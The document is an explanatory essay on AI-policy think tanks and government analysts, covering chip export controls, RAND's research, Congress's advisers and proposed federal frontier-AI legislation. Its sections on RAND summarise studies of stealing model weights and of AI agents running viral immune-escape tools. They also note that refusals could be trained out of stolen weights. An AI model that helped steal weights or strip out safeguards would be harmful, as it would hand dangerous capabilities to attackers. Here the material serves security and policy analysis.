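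CSET has since studied what the PLA wants to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposal from the same two years and found demand for software that helps commanders make decisions and for algorithms that combine data from different sensors. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of what it can do, since an army can ask for things that nobody can yet supply.

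### When AI does the research

CSET also studies questions that have little to do with China, such as the use of AI to speed up AI research. In July 2025 it held a closed workshop on the subject with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies were already using their best models this way, often before releasing them. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in half an hour what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

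Participants repeatedly warned that people will understand less of how new models work as AI systems take over more of the research, and that faster progress will leave less time to react. They disagreed about how far this would go. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress toward highly automated research and very powerful systems, or a slower rise that levels off much earlier. New data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works and could read the same results differently.

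They did broadly agree that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, is possible and that governments should prepare for it. Toner and colleagues call it a potential source of "major strategic surprise" because it could happen in secret inside a company. That company could as easily be American as Chinese, so looking only at rivalry between states misses part of the problem. Toner and colleagues suggest that governments find ways to get regular information about how much AI research is done by AI systems, since outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose.

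The subject has become more urgent since then. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who believed full automation was close, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026). Such coordination would presumably have to include China.

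### Should the United States sell China chips?

Foreign-policy institutes had an unusually concrete question to argue about in 2026 after Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. On January 13 the Commerce Department began considering export licenses case by case, and a day later Trump imposed the promised fee as an import tariff. A tariff can serve as the fee because a Taiwanese company makes the H200 and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

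In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders opposed H200 sales to China. They concede that the H200 is no longer the best American chip but say it is significantly better than what China can get at home. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so they speak only for themselves. McGuire goes further, arguing that the sales in effect abandon the policy of keeping the largest possible lead. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington institute, also opposes the sales and warns that China is using the relief to gain time while it moves to its own chips (FDD 2026).

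The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has paid more attention to the economics. Its *Export Controls* considers whether the controls should remain a security tool or become a tool of industrial policy. It notes that some analysts fear making H200s for China would use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need. CSIS can also stretch the idea of security rather far. When Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Gonawela (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* that protecting executives at such companies was now a national security issue.

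Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment have put more effort into explaining China's approach to AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) of Brookings told a House committee that China is trying to develop every layer of the technology, starting with chips and computing infrastructure. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Carnegie's Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, traced how Beijing has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it. Their colleague Sam Winter-Levy's doubts about location checks are ultimately about whether Washington still wants to keep chips from China.

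The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that the government has never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success. Security specialists disagree on this, even within CNAS. McGuire measures success by the size of the American lead, and Egan and Sanders also worry about losing an advantage. Remler focuses on what Chinese models can already do. If a Chinese model can help hackers attack a power grid, it is dangerous however far ahead the best American model is. His recommendations therefore have little to do with chips. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 it had published only three, all of them late.

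Both measures matter, but for different problems. A larger lead could help in a war over Taiwan, where the two countries' systems would face each other, but it does much less about the threat from a model that criminals anywhere can download.

The think tanks agree more about the machines that make chips. Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS argue that restricting chip sales limits what China can acquire today, while restricting equipment limits what it can produce for years. They want both restrictions, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies also wants tighter controls on equipment. The administration has closed one of the gaps IAPS warned about, the rental of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

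*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from CSET's observatory, ETO, describes a debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy H200s and develop AI faster or refuse them and build up domestic suppliers. Beijing has leaned toward refusal. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, though several of its biggest internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

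China's government is turning away chips that its own companies want, so it is probably serious about ending the dependence on American chips that supporters of the sales had hoped would continue. This strengthens Egan and Nie's case for concentrating on equipment.

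## What do RAND and governments' own analysts contribute?

CSET's researchers could count only the Chinese military contracts that the PLA chose to publish. Other analysts see unpublished government and company information because they work inside a government or because an agency has hired their organization on special terms. RAND does this kind of work for the Pentagon and also publishes a great deal about AI.

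RAND's income was $555.7 million in the year to September 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. That is about 47 times what GovAI spent in 2025. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million, and federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the American part of that. Gifts nearly tripled in a year to $96.7 million.

RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which study questions set by their sponsors. The three military centers are Project AIR FORCE, which dates from 1946; the Army's Arroyo Center; and the National Defense Research Institute, which serves the Pentagon's central offices, the Navy and the Marines. The fourth serves the Department of Homeland Security and studies borders, terrorism and disasters. But donors fund much of RAND's published work on AI, and RAND's own researchers choose the questions for that work.

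### What an FFRDC may and may not do

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services, treats an FFRDC as something between a contractor and a government office. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the rulebook, an agency may create one only if existing sources cannot meet a special research need. Unlike ordinary contractors, the center can then see sensitive government data and suppliers' private data, and use the agency's staff and buildings.

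Missile makers do not want rivals to see their designs, so the rules limit what the center may do with this access. An FFRDC may not compete with private companies for federal contracts, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. It may not manufacture in quantity unless a law authorizes it, and it may work for a second agency only if its sponsor agrees and private firms cannot do the job. It must avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. The ban on competing does not cover the parent organization, so RAND can still bid for other work.

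An agreement between an agency and its FFRDC lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the agency must review whether it still needs the center and whether the center has remained objective. The agency making that judgment is the one whose programs the center studies, so analysts who keep telling the Air Force that an aircraft it favors is a bad buy put the renewal at risk by doing their job. The long relationships that the rules encourage probably reduce this risk, since one unwelcome report is unlikely to end an arrangement that has lasted for decades.

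Many FFRDCs are laboratories, such as Los Alamos, rather than think tanks. The country's 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, all but about $500 million of it federal money, according to NCSES, the federal office for science statistics. The Defense Department's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* lists ten that the Pentagon supports, with RAND's three in the "study and analysis" group alongside one run by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

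IDA helps the Pentagon decide how to test weapons, which is harder when the software learned its behavior from data and may act differently after an update. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs, is stronger in engineering. Its best-known work on AI is ATLAS, a public catalog of ways to attack AI systems. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University helps the military build reliable software, and since 2023 it has had a team that responds to security flaws in AI systems. MITRE has also published advice on AI regulation, but an official would more naturally ask these three for help with a particular system and ask RAND whether the policy behind it makes sense.

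### RAND's AI center

Most of RAND's research on frontier AI now comes from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST is not a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). RAND formed it from two earlier centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technologies.

The merger explains CAST's unusual mix of subjects. One group of researchers estimates how much computing power and electricity frontier AI needs and studies how governments could use compute as a policy tool. Another works on detecting and containing outbreaks, and a third on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules, which might endanger all people, animals and plants. CAST also drafts and criticizes legal and policy proposals, and is developing AI analysts to do some of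 its research. The subjects overlap where AI might help someone make a biological weapon, or where someone might steal an AI model that could help.

### How to stop someone stealing a model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, concentrates on weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training process. The study cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are easier to guard than a model's design because they fill terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a design.

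The team interviewed 32 experts and reviewed the literature, then worked in stages:

1. They defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations.
2. They listed ways to steal weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that attackers had used it on real digital systems, if several experts testified to such attacks, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge.
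3. They asked experts how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, and revised the scores after further comments and workshops.
4. They described five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods of attack. Its feasibility scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so the scores are less reliable than the grid suggests. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more used to. These 18 knew the systems best, but many also had an interest in how much security their employers would seem to need.

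The study has been most useful for its vocabulary. "Security Level 3" refers to a published list of measures, so it is more specific than a company's claim to take security seriously. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier AI companies at about Level 3 in 2026, which should thwart criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the most capable governments. This is an estimate, since companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses.

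Two follow-ups in 2026 dealt with problems that the first study had set aside. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) covers the know-how that makes models better, which a spy may be able to steal with only a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation. It identifies 44 methods of attack and recommends, above all, dividing knowledge up so that few people or systems hold a complete idea. The lower levels of protection it describes resemble ordinary good practice in large companies. The highest could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, and some of these measures would take years and need government help. AI researchers make progress partly by talking to one another, so a company that adopted the highest levels could lose much of the lead it was trying to protect. The paper leaves companies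 to decide which ideas warrant such protection.

The other follow-up, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes buildings that would meet Security Level 5 for trained models. They would use one-way hardware data links and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. They would also have limited connectivity, software that operators cannot easily change and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for ordinary commercial use. RAND says they could be built today with proven technology, but it also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim still needs a practical test.

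### Can AI help somebody make a biological weapon?

In January 2024, RAND published a study comparing plans for biological attacks that people had made with and without help from language models. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and the models it tested are now long out of date.

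RAND has since started Canary with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. RAND's *Canary* describes the aim as finding dangerous capabilities before developers release a model. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic program at the conference organization TED, funds the work.

Audacious Project donors also paid for *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Biologists use specialized software to design proteins or predict how a virus will change, and running it normally takes expertise. Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could run it for someone without that expertise. The agents they tested were built on seven language models, some available only through their developers and others free to download.

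In the first test, the agents had to choose the right tool. Many models scored around 80 percent when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. They all did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what it required. Refusals caused some of that drop, because models available only through their developers often would not answer risky questions, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

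In the second test, the agents had to use two tools. EVEscape predicts which changes to a viral protein would help it escape the immune system, and the agents applied it to proteins from influenza and Lassa virus. ESM3 designs proteins, and the agents used it on a harmless fluorescent protein and on the influenza protein. They could operate both tools, but most did not succeed every time, and many failures were clumsy mistakes in handling data. Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the prompt contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail often helped with the fluorescent protein, but it made many models worse at redesigning the influenza protein.

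These tasks were deliberately simple and came at the start of a long process, and nobody made anything in a laboratory. The study therefore suggests only that agents can make the tools easier to use, and that somebody should test whether agents can design anything dangerous with them. The refusals protect the public only while the developer controls the model, because someone who stole the weights could try to train the refusals away.

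Measuring further progress is difficult because models now find many of the standard questions too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, dealt with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

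where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. On a question that matches the weaker model's ability, a model one unit stronger will succeed 73 percent of the time instead of 50. On a question four units easier, the same two models will succeed 99 and 98 percent of the time, and the question reveals almost nothing about which is better.

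Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks have become uninformative in this way. Among tasks that still distinguish between models, recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones that specialists think matter most for real risks. A benchmark's average score could hide these gains, since scores on the easy questions barely change.

### Analysts who work for legislatures

Legislators also have their own analysts. The Congressional Research Service explains existing law and sets out options without recommending any, which makes it useful to both parties. Since 2018 Congress has required it to publish its general reports, though not its memos to individual members.

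The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, makes recommendations and tracks whether agencies follow them. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Many of the lists were incomplete or inaccurate, and GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. A private think tank could hardly have done this study, because it has no right to demand an agency's records.

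Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is smaller and more like the Congressional Research Service. It writes short briefings on subjects such as AI for members of both houses, asks outside experts to review them, and makes no recommendations. The EU's Joint Research Centre advises the executive rather than the legislature, because it is the scientific service of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Since 2023 it has housed the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps the Commission examine the algorithms of large online platforms. The Joint Research Centre's scientists can influence how the Commission applies rules as well as how it writes them, but they are less independent of the Commission than POST's staff are of the British government.

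### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had a larger body for such questions. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began work in 1974 and produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Its oversight board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and equal numbers of House and Senate members. A small core staff wrote the reports with help from outside specialists. One of the last reports, *History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), was the work of a project director, a senior analyst, an intern and three contractors.

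In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $20 million a year, as part of its promise to shrink government. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so reviving it would mainly require Congress to fund it again.

In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls on Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Max Moran, who works for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes the executive branch, argues that OTA gave lawmakers a source of technical information other than the industry itself, and that closing it was an ideological attack on expertise. Six of the largest technology companies now employ about 360 lobbyists in all, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

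His history is somewhat one-sided. Many Republicans had distrusted OTA since the 1980s, when it published skeptical studies of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The studies may well have been right, but an adviser to Congress needs the trust of both parties. OTA was also slow. Its major reports often took a year or two, and an AI report that took that long would describe outdated models.

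Opponents also point out that Congress has already replaced part of the office. In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology assessment team, and the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of recreating OTA. This is the best argument against revival, because an existing agency can hire specialists without having to win back trust. But the argument holds only if Congress pays for the specialists. Moran is surely right that members need technical advice from people the industry does not employ, whichever office provides it.

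### The Commerce Department's testing center

The executive branch has its own analysts of frontier AI at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

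In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's main page about AI, edited on September 30, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The center still tests ordinary AI systems. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before companies deploy them.

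Changes of leadership have disrupted the center more than changes of name. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Meanwhile, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for an administration to reorganize the center at will, but committee approval is only an early step.

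On October 12, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

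In November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Her sources were two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer her specific questions about the center, so it remains unclear how the arrangement works in practice.

Critics told Burke that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. It could use the money, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Being closer may also be useful if the testers' warnings reach people who can act on them.

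CAISSI was never as independent as GAO, because the commerce secretary also works for the president. Its best protection against political pressure was publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, but it had stopped doing so before the reports about the White House appeared. In August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped. Burke compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash new cars and publish the results. If CAISSI still published its tests, outside specialists could compare them with their own and notice if a finding had been softened. Without those results, the public has to rely on what companies disclose and on private testers such as METR, which need the companies' permission to examine a model before its release.

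## What do the think tanks that favor lighter regulation argue?

Several American think tanks worry more about what people will lose if governments slow AI down than about what could go wrong with it, which is mostly what GovAI, CSET and RAND study. In *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with an American "try-first" one. He says that European regulators treat inventors as guilty until proven innocent, and that Congress left the internet mostly alone in the 1990s and American companies came to dominate it.

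R Street, the Cato Institute, the Abundance Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Thierer used to work, are free-market institutes. They distrust regulators in general and make many of the same arguments about AI that they made about earlier technologies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and its Center for Data Innovation are closer to industry. ITIF's donors include technology companies, and it wants public spending on research and standards as well as light rules. The conservative Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress want a government that is good at getting things built, and they accept some security rules.

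### Does existing law already cover the harms?

A landlord who uses software to turn away Black tenants breaks the same civil rights law as one who does it in person. Thierer's best evidence that old laws still work is that the Massachusetts attorney general's office stated in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, written for Cato, Huddleston (2026) adds that many arguments about AI are really older arguments about privacy, speech or children's safety online.

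But these laws mostly help after somebody has suffered harm and found out why. A job applicant may never learn that an algorithm rejected her. Lawsuits would help even less if someone used an AI system to start an epidemic, since no company could pay for the damage. Thierer accepts part of this argument and would allow new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

Free-market writers often say that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the models alone. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who had worked at Mercatus, reply that rules on uses can be just as onerous, because they can reach every bank and hospital that adopts AI. Ramakrishnan and Ball would focus regulation on the few companies at the frontier, which regulators could identify by size or spending, for example.

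### Rules based on bad forecasts

Huddleston compares predicting AI's future in 2026 to predicting the internet's future in 1996. GovAI's forecast of how many models will pass the EU's compute threshold supports her comparison.

Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction. The experts in the survey that GovAI helped run, for example, underestimated language models. A legislature that waits is therefore also relying on a forecast.

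One remedy is to let a law expire unless Congress renews it. A 2026 draft bill proposed this for most of its main provisions, which would lapse after three years. But the Cato Institute called the expiry perhaps its greatest concern, because companies could not rely on the system lasting. That worry is reasonable, but it is hard to write a law that satisfies both Cato and Huddleston.

### Small firms and fifty states

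A company with a legal department can fill in forms that would overwhelm a start-up. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors in the week after enforcement began. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. Thierer's claim that regulation "devastated" Europe's digital economy goes well beyond this evidence, since European technology companies were far behind American ones long before 2018.

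Legislators can also exempt small firms. Training a frontier model costs so much that anyone who does it can afford lawyers. The argument about compliance costs is much stronger against laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024, which covered ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans.

Thierer also objects to each state writing its own AI rules. In September 2025 he counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California. Most bills never become law, so the count exaggerates the problem. Colorado provides stronger evidence for his argument. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to override the state's AI law, and its legislators voted to delay the law.

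Thierer argues that companies will face conflicting rules, and also that they will all follow the strictest large state. These complaints do not fit together very well, because if every company follows California, they have a single standard. The real objection is then that people in Ohio never voted for that standard, which is a good objection but is about democracy more than cost.

The usual objection to blocking state AI laws is that it leaves a gap if Congress puts nothing in their place. According to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, Thierer offered as a model the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years. However, postponing a safety rule may do irreversible harm, rather than just reduce a state's revenue as postponing a tax does. The Center for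 Data Innovation was less concerned about the gap. ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) called the Senate's vote against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws a major setback in the competition with China.

### What does delay cost?

Legislators easily overlook the people a delayed product would have saved, because nobody can name them. Huddleston cites AI products that companies held back in Europe because of the GDPR, but waiting a few months for a chatbot is a small loss. Self-driving cars are a stronger example. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing them once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. They found that allowing them early could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades, depending on how quickly the cars improved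 and how many people used them.

The trial of AI tools in legal work that GovAI's economists helped run is good evidence for the benefits to growth. However, all these benefits come from using AI. Making a handful of companies publish their safety plans would hardly delay the benefits, while requiring a license for every new model might delay them a lot.

### R Street's plan for Congress

Thierer's testimony includes a fairly detailed plan for dividing the work between Washington and the states:

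1. Congress would block state rules on frontier models and the companies that develop them. NIST and its testing center would oversee safety and security instead.
2. Congress would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias before anyone uses a system. Any such rules would be federal and follow existing civil rights law.
3. NIST and the center would run a permanent working group to settle other disputes, for instance by agreeing on common definitions for state laws on child safety.

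Illinois, for example, could not require a bias audit before a company sells software that ranks job applicants, but it could sue an employer whose use of the software broke the state's discrimination law. States would also keep control of how their own police and schools use AI.

Thierer argues that state officials lack the expertise and the classified intelligence to oversee frontier models. That is often true, but his alternative depends heavily on NIST's testing center, which is small and has had problems since he testified. He says Congress can give it more money and authority. If Congress blocked the state rules first and never provided the money, hardly anyone would oversee the models.

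R Street does not always side with technology companies. In June 2026, the press reported that the White House might offer the companies preemption if they supported a package of online safety bills. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged the companies to refuse.

### Private auditors with a government license

That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the bill whose three-year limit worried Cato. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Twice a year, a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, would check these documents and how the company handles risk. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models but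 let states regulate their use.

Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, gave the Center for Data Innovation's view. She supported the reports, the auditors and the single federal standard, and asked for four changes:

- more effective independent reviews;
- a compute threshold that moves as frontier models grow;
- preemption whose scope and duration take account of the states' concerns; and
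- disclosure of AI's wider effects as well as its most dramatic failures.

The moving threshold would address much of Huddleston's worry about outdated forecasts. Maldonado does not say how to set it, but one way would be to use a fraction of the largest training run, an approach GovAI studied. She also praised the draft's spending on research, infrastructure and worker training. Cato was more guarded, warning that government-funded research can be wasteful and discourage dissent.

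More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption of state laws. In July its sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override only new state laws on matters such as audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains his support for the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The bill places developers in three tiers.

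| Developer | Revenue and development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report on each new frontier model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework, and have an auditor certify that the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed verifier judge every six months whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

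The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A new under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Without those requirements, a company in the middle tier could pass its audit by promising very little.

King likes the bill because it leaves technical standards out of the statute, so officials and verifiers can change them as AI changes. He also finds two mistakes. The first is that the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets the under secretary raise that number but not lower it, even if developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing. The second is that the tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that had spent $20 billion without selling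 anything would land in the lowest tier. King wants either figure to be enough for the top one.

He is too optimistic about the verifiers. He expects them to compete on quality, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But each developer chooses its own verifier and may prefer a lenient one, much as banks shopped around for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could take away a bad verifier's license, but only if it found out about the problem.

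The Institute for Progress takes a similar view of building and has proposed faster permits for data centers whose owners agree to strong security. Tim Fist, who works there, co-wrote the 2026 paper on how the United States should prepare for automated AI research.

### Who wants federal rules for frontier models?

The free-market institutes are more willing to accept federal rules than their general outlook suggests, partly because they have seen the government regulate by individual order instead. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was so complicated that the company cut off every customer. Cato's review of the Great American AI Act argued that published requirements and independent audits would be more predictable than orders like this. But it warned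 that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute testified to Congress that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI (Chilson 2025). A year later, his *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* urged Congress to turn the White House's short AI framework into law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Cato's condition for any federal framework is that it must override state law (Londono 2026).

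These writers mostly want federal rules to replace state laws or sudden executive orders. King also wants them for safety, because he thinks neither the industry nor the government is ready to handle the risks of frontier AI alone. This is their main disagreement, and it explains why King can accept a bill that overrides so few state laws.

Supporters of stricter rules are divided too. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the first draft "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. But King quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and argues that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

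The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms produced another disagreement. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for light rules, since President Trump could veto heavier ones. Thierer, in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), expects no comprehensive law and predicts that Congress will spend its time on investigations while the states keep legislating.

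### Should Washington track exported chips?

The Foundation for American Innovation also supports the Chip Security Act and its location checks. The foundation's paper *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that the United States can sell its technology much more widely if it knows that the chips stay with their intended buyers. Chipmakers could choose how to check, including by on-site inspection. The foundation also backs a second bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected in smuggling cases.

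The paper overstates the technology's reliability. It reports that location checks based on reply times have a median error of about 60 miles, and concludes that they can identify the right country almost perfectly. But half of all estimates are off by more than that, which matters in a country such as Vietnam that borders China.

The conservative Heritage Foundation also supports the Chips Security Act, while ITIF has argued more generally that export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and help Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association still opposes the bill and calls its security features "complex, costly, and unproven", according to NBC News' *Chips Security Act Gains Industry Support*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required features could make the chips easier to attack.

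The seriousness of that danger depends on how chips are checked, since an inspector's visit adds no software to a chip. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* shares Nvidia's worry about foreign buyers' trust. However, it objects only to a government mandate and accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips. Voluntary checks would be easier to trust, but smugglers can skip them.

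## What do the institutes focused on rights and present harms argue?

Institutes focused on rights and present harms want AI policy to start with people whom automated systems have already affected, including workers, and with the market power of a few companies. For example, a benefits office may cut someone's payments because of a faulty calculation, or the police may arrest a man because a face-recognition system confused him with somebody else. Like job applicants, these people may never learn that software has harmed them.

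The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, which Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West published in June 2025, makes the broadest case. AI Now, a policy institute founded in New York in 2017, thinks the question is whether the power of OpenAI and its backer Microsoft is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. Large models need computing power, data and money on a scale that only a few companies can afford, so research that improves models by making them bigger also keeps those companies ahead.

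AI Now also argues that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". Employers, banks and immigration authorities choose the systems, and the people being judged usually cannot opt out or appeal. A less biased hiring tool would not solve this, because applicants still could not see how it worked or challenge its decision. AI Now therefore favors antitrust cases and organized opposition over technical fixes.

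Some of AI Now's economic analysis is out of date. It said in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had since reported two profitable quarters in a row. AI Now's argument about power still holds, because it argues that the problem exists whether or not the technology works well, and a profitable AI industry would probably be more powerful than an unprofitable one.

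### How the other institutes work

Data & Society, also in New York, employs social scientists who study how people live and work with automated systems, often through interviews and observation. Two of its researchers, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, studied a hospital tool that warns of sepsis. They found that nurses did a lot of unrecognized work to make the warnings useful to doctors. A test of the software's accuracy would have missed this work. The study covered only one hospital, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

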